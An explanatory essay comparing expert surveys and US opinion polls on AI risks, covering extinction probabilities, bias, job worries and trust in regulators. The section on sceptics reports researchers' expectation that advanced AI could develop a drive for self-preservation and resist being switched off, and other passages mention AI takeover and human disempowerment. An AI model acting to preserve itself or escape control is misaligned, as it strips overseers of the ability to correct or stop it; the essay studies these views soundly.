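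In a 2025 paper, Mowafak Allaham, Kimon Kieslich and Nicholas Diakopoulos studied how news outlets in 27 countries cover the harms of AI. Broad risks to society received the most coverage, followed by legal risks and threats to people's rights. Existential risks ranked below unsafe content and effects on people's thinking, and above only environmental risks among the main categories. One would expect existential risks to come first if talk of extinction had crowded other dangers out of the news.

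Both studies count what journalists published, so neither can show what editors rejected or what readers remembered. A ranking by number of articles also gives a short item on a chatbot's mistake the same weight as a front-page story about human extinction. A count of risks by subject would not show whether a newspaper that regularly covers discrimination quotes anyone who has experienced it.

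## What surveys of experts show

Signatures on open letters cannot show how many AI researchers fear extinction. Surveys should help because they put the same questions to everyone on a list, but their results seem to conflict, mostly because the organisers asked different groups and put the question in different ways. In a 2023 survey, more than half of the researchers gave at least a 5% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. In a 2024 survey, only 3% named existential risk as their greatest worry about AI. Among AI safety leaders polled in February 2026, the median estimate for extinction or permanent human disempowerment was 25%.

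### Who counts as an expert

No register of AI experts exists, so every survey team has to make its own list. For *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) took names from arXiv, a website where researchers post papers, often before peer review. Anyone who had co-written a paper in one of its four main AI categories since 2020 could be on the list, including engineers who apply AI and social scientists who study it. The team, based at University College London, emailed 99,516 people in the summer of 2024 and analysed replies from 4,260 of them (4.3%). The reported response rate of 7.6% is higher because it counts everyone who began the survey.

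AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley that studies the future of AI, surveyed only people who had published in the previous year at one of six leading conferences and journals. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports 2,778 replies, received in October 2023. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* puts the number of invitations at about 20,000, so roughly 14% replied.

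In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) investigated the reasons for people's "P(doom)", slang for the probability they give to an AI catastrophe. Field accepted anyone with a year's work in machine learning or a peer-reviewed paper. Most of those emailed had published at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, but Field also wrote to PhD students, personal contacts and fellows of the AI safety programme that funded the study.

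The other two groups are more select. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports the views of a standing panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers and economists. The institute also questions superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting contests. The organisers of a small meeting about existential risk polled the AI safety leaders before they attended.

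| Survey | Who counted as an expert | When | Replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues | Recent authors at six leading venues | October 2023 | 2,778 of about 20,000 |
| O'Donovan and colleagues | Authors of AI papers on arXiv | June–July 2024 | 4,260 of 99,516 |
| Field | People with a year's work or a paper in machine learning | Published 2025 | 111 of about 1,090 |
| Meeting of AI safety leaders | People attending the meeting | February 2026 | 59 who allowed publication |
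| Forecasting Research Institute | Members of its panel | May–June 2026 | Standing panel |

Each definition leaves some people out. The AI Impacts list covered neither FAccT nor AIES, so it would have missed a researcher who had spent ten years auditing bail scores and publishing at FAccT. The UCL list misses company researchers who never publish. The meeting drew people who had already decided to devote their careers to existential risk.

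Survey results depend on who is asked, even when the question is the same. Grace and colleagues cite a 2022 forecasting exercise that asked several groups how likely AI was to cause human extinction by 2100. The median estimate was 0.38% among superforecasters, 3% among AI experts and 4.75% among specialists in existential risk. Answers also differ by employer. In the Pew Research Center's *Views of risks, opportunities and regulation of AI*, experts at universities were much more likely than those in industry to lack confidence that companies would use AI responsibly.

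### Where the 5% comes from

Grace and colleagues asked researchers to assume that machines will at some point be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, which the survey called "high-level machine intelligence". The researchers then divided 100% probability among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". For the worst outcome, the median answer was 5% and the mean 9%, and 38% of respondents gave it at least a 10% chance.

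These three figures describe the same answers. Suppose nine researchers give the worst outcome the following probabilities:

0%, 1%, 1%, 2%, **5%**, 10%, 10%, 12%, 40%

The median, or middle answer, is 5%. The mean is 9%, the sum of the answers (81) divided by nine. Four of the nine researchers, or 44%, gave at least 10%. If the most worried researcher raises their answer from 40% to 85%, the mean rises to 14% while the median stays at 5%.

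A similar shift happened in the other direction between AI Impacts' 2022 and 2023 surveys. The mean fell from 14% to 9% because fewer people gave high answers, but the median stayed at 5%. Newspapers reported that researchers "think there's a 5 percent chance" of AI wiping out humanity, as if they had agreed on that figure, though in the invented group only one person in nine gives that answer.

Wording also affected the result, though less than one might expect. Besides the general question, each respondent got one of three questions that mentioned extinction directly, together with "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of the human species. Depending on the version, 41%, 47% or 51% of respondents put the probability at 10% or more. The highest share came from the question about extinction through people's inability to control AI. The 47% came from a question about extinction from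 AI by any route, which must be at least as likely because it includes loss of control. Different people answered the two versions and the gap is small enough to be chance, but nothing suggests that respondents gave lower estimates for the narrower question, as careful forecasters should.

The way questions were asked mattered far more for dates. The combined forecast gave an even chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2047, but for the similar-sounding milestone of machines being able to do every occupation, the date was 2116. People asked to name a year for a given probability also expected high-level machine intelligence in 17 years, against 34 for people asked to give a probability for a given year.

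### Naming one worry

O'Donovan and colleagues asked an open-ended question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?", instead of asking for probabilities, and 3,718 people answered. In Karanam's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, the team's main coder describes trying to sort the answers automatically, then giving up and reading thousands of them by hand. The team ended up with 51 categories and assigned each answer to up to three.

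No single worry dominated. Malicious use was the most common, at 10.6% of answers, followed by misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and jobs (7.1%). Bias made up 4.5% of answers, alignment and control 4.0%, and existential risk 3.4%.

When the same people ticked harms on a ready-made list, 77% chose misinformation, 65% the use of personal data without consent and 59% cybercrime, according to Tech Brew's *AI researchers are split on how AI will impact society* (2025). When asked for "one thing" in the same month, 8.8% named misinformation. A list reminds people of harms they might not have thought of and lets them choose several, while the "one thing" question allows only one answer.

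The low figure for existential risk, 3%, also depends on how the coders defined their categories. They put an answer about "rogue AI taking over" under existential risk, but put a fear of delegating important decisions to AI without knowing whether it shared our interests under alignment. Adding alignment and control, advanced AI, and disempowerment to existential risk gives at most 10.4% of answers, about as much as malicious use. But other groups could be enlarged in the same way: malicious use, misuse, overuse and uncritical use together account for nearly 25%. Karanam accepts that the 3% "doesn't tell the full story" but maintains that fears about advanced AI are a small part of the picture.

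O'Donovan and colleagues call the 3% a corrective to AI safety's focus on speculative, long-term risks. But only slightly more people named algorithmic bias first, so if a low share were a reason to give a risk less attention, that would apply to algorithmic bias too.

### How one person could give all these answers

A researcher could give the majority answer in all three surveys without contradicting herself. For example, someone who works on translation software might think there is a 5% chance that advanced AI will eventually end in extinction, and be almost certain that fake videos will disrupt the next election. In the AI Impacts survey, she would be among the 58% who gave the worst outcome at least a 5% chance. In the UCL survey, she would write "fake news" and join the 97% who did not name existential risk. In Field's survey, she might agree with the 77% who said technical researchers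 should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

The answers are still odd, because a person who fully believed in a risk as large as a 5% chance of everyone dying might be expected to name it first. One explanation is that people worry more about minor problems that are near and likely than about a remote disaster. Another is that researchers don't take their own percentages very seriously. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, told Scientific American that he doubted most respondents were "performing a careful risk analysis". The two surveys cannot distinguish between these explanations, since respondents did not have to justify their numbers or say what they would give up to reduce the risk.

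### From fifty deaths to extinction

Questions about AI disasters also differ in how bad the disaster has to be. In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel how likely AI was to cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage before the end of 2050. The median expert said 62% and the median superforecaster 70%. Forecasters most often expected such an event to result from errors in critical infrastructure or cyberattacks.

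The panel also considered a catastrophe in which AI causes the deaths of more than a tenth of the world's people (about 800 million) within five years. The experts answered for two scenarios. In the slow one, AI is only a capable assistant in 2030, and in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

| Median expert's chance of catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
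|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

These estimates are conditional, so none of them is the panel's overall forecast. Someone who accepted the figures for 2100 and gave rapid progress a 25% chance and slow progress a 75% chance would reach an overall estimate of 4% (0.25 × 10% + 0.75 × 2%). Someone certain of rapid progress would say 10%. Two people can therefore agree about how dangerous very capable AI would be but give different overall estimates because they disagree about how soon it will come.

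The AI safety leaders' 25% is higher for several reasons. Their question was about extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 from any cause, including nuclear war and pandemics. It also covered futures in which people survive but lack control. Respondents understood "disempowerment" differently. One put extinction alone below 10% but thought disempowerment was a significant possibility. Another would not call it disempowerment if human preferences still had a major influence on the future.

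The main reason for the difference is probably who attended. Estimates ranged from 5% to 95%, so the least worried person who answered gave the same figure as the median researcher in 2023. The attendees also expected powerful AI much sooner. Their median date for a 50% chance of AI able to do more than 90% of the jobs of 2025, including manual work, was 2033. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave 2050 for a milestone that sets a higher standard but excludes physical work. People who expect AI to remain manageable for decades have little reason to make a career of existential risk, so a poll of those who did will find more alarm than a poll of machine-learning authors. The 25% figure fairly describes what leading people in AI safety think, but it is little guide to the views of researchers in general.

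### Bias and catastrophe in the same survey

Researchers have rated unfairness as a serious problem for years. In 2019, Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues surveyed 524 authors from two machine-learning conferences, 17% of those contacted, for *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021). Each respondent rated the importance of managing five issues drawn at random from a list of 13. Preventing bias in criminal justice and preventing critical failures of AI systems were both among the top five. Preventing bias in hiring ranked slightly lower.

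In 2023, Grace and colleagues asked 1,345 machine-learning authors how much concern eleven AI scenarios deserved over the next thirty years. The spread of false information ranked highest, with 86% choosing "substantial" or "extreme" concern. The figure was 73% for dangerous groups using AI to make weapons such as engineered viruses, and 71% for AI worsening economic inequality. By the share who chose "extreme", biased systems that make injustice worse, a central worry of AI ethics, came sixth. That was just ahead of a central worry of AI safety, a catastrophe caused by a powerful AI with badly set goals. Both ranked below deepfakes and dictators' use of AI.

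If 73% are concerned about engineered weapons and 71% about inequality, at least 44% must be concerned about both, since the two shares add up to 144%. The totals do not directly show the actual overlap, but even the minimum is a large group that worries about both a catastrophe and an injustice. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that experts have to choose between the two concerns.

The UCL survey weakly supports the same conclusion. Researchers who thought human-level AI inevitable were more likely than those who did not to name existential risk or alignment (5% against 1%), and also to name privacy (5% against 2%). Mentions of bias differed by gender, with 8% of women and 4% of men naming it. Of the 59 AI safety leaders, 43 wanted more resources for preventing people from using AI to seize power. On average, the leaders wanted slightly fewer resources for preventing takeover by AI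 itself. Concentrated power is also a long-standing concern in AI ethics, so the two communities' priorities may be closer than their reputations suggest. A better test would be to publish the correlation between individuals' ratings of bias and of loss of control.

About 70% of respondents in 2023 also wanted society to give "AI safety research" a higher priority. AI Impacts defined the term as any research aimed mainly at minimising the risks of AI, which would include work on fair bail scores. Listing bias among the examples, as the survey did for half the respondents, made no difference to the result. The 70% therefore measures support for reducing harm from AI in general, rather than for the work of either community alone.

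### Do sceptics know the arguments?

Field found that opinions about catastrophe cluster. People who see AI as a controllable tool tend to think that future systems will have no goals of their own, that we can always switch off a system that misbehaves, and that talk of catastrophe is overstated. Those who see AI as a potentially uncontrollable agent expect advanced systems to develop a drive for self-preservation.

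Many respondents did not know the idea behind that expectation, instrumental convergence: 63% had never heard of it or had only heard the name. The share who knew it well or fairly well was 21%, which Field's abstract wrongly gives as the share who had heard of it. The alignment problem was more familiar, though a third knew no more than its name. Of those who knew about scalable oversight, the study of how to supervise systems more capable than their supervisors, 15% agreed that we can always turn AI off, compared with 41% of the others.

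Field suggests that some scepticism may come from not knowing the literature. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking catastrophic risks overstated was weak, at −0.23, so one accounts for about 5% of the variation in the other. The causation could also run the other way, because someone who finds the subject implausible is unlikely to read about it. About ten of the 111 respondents were AI safety researchers, who know the vocabulary and share the worry, and their inclusion would produce some correlation even if reading had never changed anyone's mind.

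Although 77% of respondents thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, 43% thought those risks were generally overstated. At least a fifth of the sample must have agreed with both statements, so a campaigner on either side could mislead readers by quoting only one of the results.

### Objections and replies

The most obvious weakness of these large surveys is self-selection, since between 83% and 96% of the researchers invited did not answer. Grace and colleagues checked whether some groups were more likely to reply and found that most responded at similar rates. That is reassuring about seniority or region, but it doesn't show whether researchers with different opinions were equally likely to reply. Dietterich declined an invitation after reading the questions because he thought many of them took "the AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". If many sceptics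 did the same, the published estimates are too high.

About 1,030 respondents gave the worst outcome at least a 10% chance. If every researcher who ignored the invitation would have given it a lower chance, the true share among the 20,000 invited would be 5% instead of 38%. Even under this extreme assumption, about a thousand published researchers have a serious worry. The survey shows that the concern extends well beyond a few famous signatories, but it cannot establish what proportion of researchers share it.

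Margaret Mitchell, who co-wrote the reply to the pause letter, told Scientific American that the list of venues should have included FAccT and AIES. Including them would probably have changed the headline figure little. AI ethics accounted for 6% of papers in Silva's count of ten conferences. If AI ethics researchers had made up 6% of respondents, and none of them had given 10% or more, the 38% would have fallen to about 36%. The omission matters more for how the survey defined expertise. Mitchell also suspected that busy senior people ignore such emails, as she had, and that junior people answer them. Grace and colleagues found that seniority made little difference to the estimates.

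Other critics object to the questions. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher in Amsterdam, took part and regretted it because the survey asked about extinction without specifying how it would happen. Dietterich objected to having to assume that high-level machine intelligence will be built. Some also suspect the organisers' motives because AI Impacts has received money from funders linked to effective altruism. Katja Grace, its lead researcher, replied that it is worth having at least one survey on whether AI researchers take existential risk seriously, and pointed out that she had written a detailed case against expecting AI to cause extinction.

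O'Donovan and colleagues add that asking researchers for probabilities treats them as if they had privileged knowledge of the future and hides the variety of their views. The charge of hiding variety is too harsh, because the 2023 survey published the spread of answers and asked about bias and inequality as well as extinction. The criticism about privileged knowledge is fair, and Grace and colleagues largely concede it: AI researchers are experts in AI, not in forecasting, and their predictions are no "reliable guide to objective truth".

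Experts' forecasting record gives reason for caution. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the forecast date for high-level machine intelligence moved 13 years closer. In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel how long a software task AI would complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year, with length measured by the time a human expert needs. The median expert said 3.4 hours. On 8 May, before the survey closed, the testing organisation METR reported a model that could complete tasks of 3.1 hours, more than double the figure when the survey opened. To address this problem, the institute questions the same people repeatedly, compares experts with superforecasters and includes questions that will be resolved soon, but nobody can score a forecast of extinction by 2100 in time for the score to be useful.

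Surveys that ask researchers about their worries do not depend on the researchers' forecasting record, but only because a worry is not a prediction that could turn out wrong. The answers are good evidence of what researchers care about, but no better than their probability estimates as evidence of what will happen.

### What researchers want from the public

The UCL survey also asked what part other people should play. *Visions, values, voices* (UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation, 2025), the survey's first report, found that researchers want the public involved "downstream, not upstream", meaning after the main choices about a technology have been made. With a bail score, for example, defendants might comment on how judges use it but would not help decide whether to build it. This usually counts as consultation on Arnstein's ladder.

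The report connects this with a "deficit model" of the public, the assumption that people distrust AI because they do not understand it. Roshni Modhvadia of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, disputes this assumption in *What Do You Think About AI?* (Communications of the ACM). Her institute's surveys suggest that people have nuanced views of what AI might mean for society even without knowing the technical details. But AI researchers elsewhere seem to share the assumption. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, 55% said that misunderstandings of AI research explained people's concerns about future risks "to a large extent" or "almost entirely".

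Most researchers in the UCL sample thought the technology industry had too big a role in setting research priorities, and two-thirds agreed that those who create AI systems should be responsible for their effects. But few seem to see public involvement as the solution. When naming their greatest worry, about 200 of the 3,718 respondents wrote that people misunderstand AI, and about four wrote that nobody asks the public before deploying it.

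## What opinion polls of the public show

At least six organisations polled Americans about AI in September and October 2026. Most respondents were worried about AI, and most wanted slower development and stricter rules. The size of those majorities depended on how pollsters asked the question. The polls provide much less information about which rules people want or who should write them.

### Polls from the autumn of 2026

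The most reliable polls use probability samples, in which pollsters choose people at random from nearly the whole population. Anyone can sign up for an opt-in poll, so the people who answer may be unusual or careless. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, gives an extreme example. In one opt-in poll, 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth. When the Pew Research Center asked its randomly recruited panel the same question, 3% agreed.

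AP-NORC, a partnership between the Associated Press and a research institute at the University of Chicago, interviewed a probability sample of 2,140 adults from 24 to 28 September. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% thought AI was developing too quickly in the United States and 8% thought it was developing too slowly. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) gives the share who thought the pace was about right as 27%. About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting workers.

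AP-NORC gives a margin of error of 2.9 percentage points. A purely random sample of 2,140 people would have a margin of about 2.1 points, and one of about 1,140 would have a margin of 2.9. The reported margin is probably larger because pollsters give extra weight to the kinds of people who are hard to reach. It covers only chance variation in who was sampled, not the effect of the question on people's answers.

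Also in September, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked, "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?" In reply, 38% of adults said "very", 35% "somewhat", 14% "not so" and 11% "not at all". The headline adds the first two figures to get 73%. Roser takes this to mean that most Americans believe AI could threaten humanity's survival, which is fair if "could" includes a small risk. Because the question says "could potentially", someone who puts the chance at 1% and someone who puts it at 20% can both honestly answer "somewhat concerned".

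Not all of these people feared losing control of AI. When Quinnipiac asked which worried them more, 52% chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents. Someone who fears that terrorists will use AI to design a virus would be counted in both the 73% and the 52%, but that is a fear of misuse, which calls for different safeguards than loss of control does.

CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reports that in September, most Americans worried about AI models harming people on their own initiative. This is compatible with Quinnipiac's 33%, because Quinnipiac made people choose between two worries that many probably share. CBS also found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

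Pew surveyed 5,273 adults from 12 to 18 October. *Americans' Views of AI Turned More Negative in 2026* (Park, 2026) reports that more people than before worried that AI was moving too fast. The share expecting AI to be bad for the environment and for schools over the next 20 years rose sharply, mainly because young adults had changed their minds.

### How the question changes the answer

Polls on whether people like AI differ in whether they allow a middle answer. Quinnipiac asks only whether AI will do more good or more harm in people's daily lives. Pew also lets people say that they are equally concerned and excited. *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, by the progressive polling project Navigator Research, includes the answer "equally anxious and hopeful". Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact*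 reports what people expect AI to do to the country over ten years, and Semafor's *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds* covers a Gallup poll about the harm and good AI does. All five polls date from 2026.

| Poll | Opposite answers | Negative | Positive | Gave neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac, March | More harm, more good | 55% | 34% | 11% |
| Navigator, October | More anxious, more hopeful | 40% | 27% | 33% |
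| Annenberg, June–July | Negative impact, positive impact | 42% | 17% | 41% |
| Pew, June | More concerned, more excited | 52% | 9% | 39% |
| Gallup, May | More harm, more good | Nearly 40% | 9% | About half |

Negative views outnumber positive ones in every row of this table. That is also Roser's main point about the five polls he compared, four of which are included here. But a journalist could truthfully report that pessimists outnumber optimists by almost six to one, citing Pew, or by about eight to five, citing Quinnipiac. Gallup and Quinnipiac are the best polls to compare because both ask about harm and good. Gallup's negative share is about a quarter lower than Quinnipiac's, and its positive share is about three-quarters lower. Many who tell Quinnipiac that AI will do more good than harm seem to hold that view only mildly.

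A middle answer can also hide a trend. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (Park, 2026) shows that the share of Americans who told Pew they were more concerned than excited rose from 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023, then stayed between 50% and 52% until 2026. Other polls recorded a clear change late in that period. The share telling Quinnipiac that AI would do more harm than good rose from 44% in April 2025 to 53% in September 2026, and Gallup's figure rose from 31% to nearly 40% in a year. Someone who was slightly more concerned than excited in 2023 and is now very worried gives Pew the same answer both times.

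Comparisons with 2021 need extra care. Roser notes that Pew prefaced the question that year with a short definition of AI programs that mentioned recognising speech or pictures. Those examples may have made AI sound less threatening than it does to someone thinking of a chatbot.

Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) describes a February 2026 survey of 5,119 adults that let people say they were unsure. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* reports that 63% said too quickly, 19% about right, 2% too slowly and 16% not sure. In AP-NORC's September poll, almost everyone picked one of the three definite answers. The "too fast" share was nearly the same, at 64%, while the other two were higher by 14 points in total. Unsure people may mostly say the pace is about right when pressed. This suggests that the majority who find AI too fast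 hold their view more firmly than the minority who are content, though that is only a plausible reading because opinion also moved between February and September.

Poll results change much more when a question poses a trade-off. In the AP-NORC poll, slightly under half of adults thought it highly important for the government to compete with China on AI. In December 2025, Fox News asked registered voters to choose between a careful approach that manages potential risks and rapid advancement to stay ahead of countries like China. Eight in ten chose the careful approach and two in ten chose speed (Balara, 2025, *Voters say go slow on AI development*). Many people evidently want to compete with China, but not recklessly. The word "careful" also made the first option more popular, since few people will say they oppose being careful.

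### Bias, and decisions about people

In 2024, Pew Research Center asked the public and AI experts the same questions, and 55% of each group said they were extremely or very concerned about bias in decisions made by AI. Among the public, similar shares were worried about losing jobs (56%) and human connection (57%), and a somewhat larger share was worried about inaccurate information (66%). Algorithmic fairness therefore concerns the public as well as specialists, at least when pollsters ask about it.

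Pew also asked how well the people who design AI take different groups' experiences and views into account. The figures show the share answering "very" or "somewhat" well.

| Whose views | Experts | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 75% | 42% |
| Women | 44% | 27% |
| White adults | 73% | 40% |
| Asian adults | 50% | 25% |
| Black adults | 27% | 19% |
| Hispanic adults | 25% | 17% |

About four in ten people were unsure how well designers consider different groups' views, which makes the public appear to think that designers neglect everybody. Among those with an opinion, roughly two-thirds thought that designers considered White adults' views well, and about a third thought so of Black adults' views. Those proportions are close to the experts' figures, so people who have an opinion largely agree with the experts about whose views designers neglect.

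Among experts, 27% of women and 50% of men thought that AI designers took women's views into account well, as did 22% of women and 33% of men in the general public. Female experts were far more worried about bias than male experts, whereas men and women in the general public barely differed. Pew could not report Black or Hispanic experts' opinions separately because too few of them took part, which is some evidence about who designs AI.

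People's views of particular decisions are more revealing than their views of bias in general. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) asked 1,562 adults in April 2025 whether they would be comfortable with an AI tool doing four jobs:

| Use of the tool | Comfortable | Not comfortable |
|---|---|---|
| Screening health insurance claims | 23% | 71% |
| Screening loan applications | 27% | 67% |
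| Screening job applications | 30% | 64% |
| Helping police to identify suspects | 53% | 42% |

The low figure for insurance claims fits a later poll. *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare* (Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini, 2026) reports a June 2026 Pew survey of 3,488 adults, who were least willing to let AI decide on insurance claims and most willing to let it translate for patients. Sixty percent were uncomfortable with AI doing tasks such as diagnosis and treatment, while 30% were comfortable. Respondents generally wanted a person to review what the AI did.

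Police use of face recognition is the only item on the list that a majority accepts, which is surprising given the uneven error rates that Buolamwini and Gebru found. The wording may be part of the reason, because the tool would "assist" police but "screen" job applicants, and screening sounds more like deciding. Quinnipiac's business analyst Tamilla Triantoro suggests another explanation, that people see police technology as protecting society and the other tools as judging them personally.

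Some groups are more likely than others to feel judged by AI rather than protected by it. In a survey of 3,513 UK residents by the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, 39% of respondents were concerned about police use of facial recognition, compared with 57% of Black respondents. A national average barely reflects such a difference. If a group makes up 5% of a sample and its figure is 18 points higher than everyone else's, it raises the overall result by less than one point. A poll of 2,000 people would include only about 100 members of that group, and the margin of error for their answers would be about ten points even if they were a random sample. To learn what affected people think, pollsters need to interview extra members of these groups, and often have to recruit them outside ordinary panels.

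In Pew's 2024 survey, only 10% of the public thought that AI would make better parole decisions than the people who now make them, the lowest figure for any task listed. This strongly suggests that Americans distrust AI in criminal justice. But very few respondents can have been awaiting a parole hearing, and someone who expects to face a harsh board might prefer AI.

### Where experts and the public part ways

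Pew's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) compares 1,013 AI experts with 5,410 members of the public. The experts lived in the United States and had written papers for, or spoken at, any of 21 AI conferences in 2023 and 2024. Some of those conferences dealt with policy, ethics or social science, so the sample covers a broader range of fields than AI Impacts' list of machine-learning venues. The expert results describe only those who replied.

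| | Experts | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Expect AI to be good for the country over 20 years | 56% | 17% |
| Expect AI to benefit them personally | 76% | 24% |
| Expect AI to mean fewer jobs | 39% | 64% |
| Fear that regulation will be too weak more than too strict | 56% | About 60% |
| Have little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI | 53% | 62% |
| Have little or no confidence in companies to be responsible | 55% | 59% |
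| Want more control over how AI is used in their lives | 57% | 55% |

AI experts and the public disagree strongly about what AI will do but hardly at all about how well institutions will handle it. Many AI researchers attribute public concern to misunderstanding. That might explain why the public expects less benefit, but it does not easily explain the public's distrust on regulation and company behaviour, because experts are nearly as distrustful.

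Experts are sometimes more pessimistic than the public. For example, 62% of experts expected fewer jobs for truck drivers, compared with 33% of the public. In the same survey, 51% of experts but only 19% of the public thought that AI would drive people around better than a human does. The public therefore seems calmer about driving jobs partly because it doubts AI's driving ability, and that calm could disappear as driverless vehicles spread.

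Men are over-represented among experts, which explains a small part of the gap in optimism between experts and the public. Among the experts, 63% of men and 36% of women expected AI to be good for the country. The overall figure of 56% implies that about three-quarters of the experts were men. With equal numbers of men and women, it would have been about 50%, still nearly three times the public's 17%. Even female experts were more optimistic than men in the general public, 22% of whom expected a good result. Interests probably matter too, since people who build AI for a living have more reason than cashiers to expect to benefit personally.

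A more recent comparison shows the same disagreement about the future. In *The AI expectations gap*, published in October 2026, Anthropic reports that 91% of the staff who answered its survey expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of American adults. The two groups largely agreed about what AI could already do. Anthropic's staff have a financial and professional stake in its progress and do not represent experts in general, but they may also have seen unreleased systems.

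### Who worries most

Many Democrats and Republicans worry about AI, although Democrats now worry more. In the AP-NORC poll, 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans thought AI was developing too quickly. The gap was narrower in Pew's June survey, with 56% of Democrats and 49% of Republicans more concerned than excited.

Americans' trust in the government to regulate AI seems to depend on which party holds the presidency. In 2024, under President Biden, 70% of Republicans and 54% of Democrats had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* reports that by February 2026, with President Trump in office, the parties' positions had reversed. Answers to questions about AI regulation may therefore partly reflect people's views of the president.

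Women are more worried than men. In October 2026, Navigator Research found that 45% of women were more anxious than hopeful and 21% were more hopeful than anxious. Men were evenly split, at 34% and 35%.

Income made an even bigger difference in April 2025, when 60% of people in households earning more than $200,000 a year told Quinnipiac that AI would do more good than harm in their daily lives, compared with 26% in households earning less than $50,000. These figures show that people with less money expect more harm from AI in everyday life, but they don't test the charge that extinction is a worry of the elite.

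Age has a less obvious effect. Young adults use AI more than older people but have recently become more hostile to it. Nearly half of Americans aged 18 to 29 told Gallup in 2026 that AI does more harm than good. Yet frequent users are generally more hopeful about AI. In Navigator's poll, 40% of them were more hopeful and 26% more anxious, compared with 11% and 58% of people who rarely or never used it. Using AI may make people more comfortable with it, or people already comfortable with it may use it more. Either way, greater use has not been enough to win over young adults, many of whom are worried about finding work.

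### Whom people would trust to decide

Few Americans want AI companies to be in charge. Quinnipiac found in September 2026 that 74% had little or no trust in the companies' leaders, including 45% who had none. Gallup (2026) asked about businesses in general and found that 27% trusted them a lot or somewhat to use AI responsibly, down from 31% a year earlier.

Public trust in politicians on AI is also low. In the AP-NORC poll, 23% of adults trusted the Democratic Party more to handle AI, 21% trusted the Republican Party more, and 39% thought neither could do a good job. Only 31% approved of how President Trump was handling AI.

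Independent experts are more popular. Navigator Research asked people to pick the three bodies they would trust most to regulate AI:

- 48% picked independent experts from outside government and the industry.
- 33% picked a new federal agency for AI, similar to the one that approves medicines.
- 21% picked AI companies, and another 21% an international organisation.
- 17% trusted nobody on the list.

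The Future of Life Institute (2025) found a similar order when it asked who should determine how advanced AI develops. Respondents put international scientific organisations, national regulators and independent scientific organisations ahead of AI companies. The two organisations used different questions, so the agreement between their results carries some weight. Still, "independent expert" is an attractive label, and people might think differently of a real committee once they knew who had appointed it and where its members used to work. AI ethics and AI safety researchers also argue about which experts to choose.

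None of the answers Navigator reports would give ordinary people a role, so its poll cannot show whether Americans would prefer a citizens' panel or a referendum. The 55% who told Pew they want more control were talking about AI in their own lives. A switch that turns off a chatbot could satisfy that wish without giving them any say in how a company trains its next model. An earlier Quinnipiac question, on whether the people and organisations leading AI development represent the respondent's interests, is closer to the subject of participation. In response, 5% thought they did, 37% thought they did not, and 54% said they did not know enough to say.

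### Worry on request

People who answer a poll question about extinction may not have been thinking about it before they were asked. In October 2026, Navigator Research asked Americans to choose five issues that the president and Congress should focus on. AI was chosen by 21%, three times as many as in December 2025. Healthcare got 41%, jobs and the economy 44%, and inflation and the cost of living 61%.

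If both polls are accurate, at least half of American adults (73% minus 21%, or 52%) are concerned that AI might threaten human survival but leave it out of their top five. They may think the danger is distant or unlikely, or doubt that politicians can do anything about it. They may also have agreed that it sounded worrying and then forgotten about it.

Navigator asked people to choose the two aspects of AI that concerned them most. The most common choice, at 44%, was safety and security, which combined cyberattacks, scams, dangerous weapons and AI threatening humanity. The result therefore does not show how many people were worried about scams such as voice cloning and how many were worried about human extinction.

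Some pollsters avoid lists. For Slingshot Strategies' *Americans on AI, In Their Own Words*, a consultancy asked 1,087 adults open-ended questions in spring 2026, recorded their spoken replies and sorted them afterwards. This lets people raise a subject such as bias unprompted, though being asked about AI at all still prompts them to worry about it. It also gives the people who sort the answers more influence, as it did in the UCL survey of researchers.

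### From an opinion to a policy

The Future of Life Institute wants a ban on superintelligence to last until there is "strong public buy-in", so it matters whether a poll could show that such buy-in exists. In the institute's own poll of October 2025, just under two-thirds of American adults supported an immediate pause in developing advanced AI until someone proves it safe. In a September 2026 Quinnipiac poll that offered four views of what AI companies should do, only 30% chose to stop developing powerful systems until their safety can be evaluated, while 47% chose to slow down.

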